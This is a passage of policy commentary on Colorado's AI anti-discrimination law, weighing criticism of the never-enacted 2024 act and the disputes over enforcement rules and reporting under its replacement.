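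Those who considered the 2024 act unworkable also have a case. The act left "reasonable care" undefined for a new kind of harm, and its presumption and defense were badly drafted. But an amendment or the attorney general's rules could have fixed these faults. Nobody knows whether the act as a whole would have worked, because it never took effect. Colorado could have gathered evidence through a limited trial, such as requiring impact assessments only from employers with more than 1,000 staff for the first two years.

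The dispute is now over the rules for the new act. Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but the Chamber objects that this promise doesn't bind him. EPIC and two other advocacy groups object that the draft rules would let deployers evade their responsibilities. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has filed, how many companies it gave a chance to cure violations, and how many of those failed to do so. Because companies no longer have to look for bias, those figures will reflect missing notices more than discrimination.
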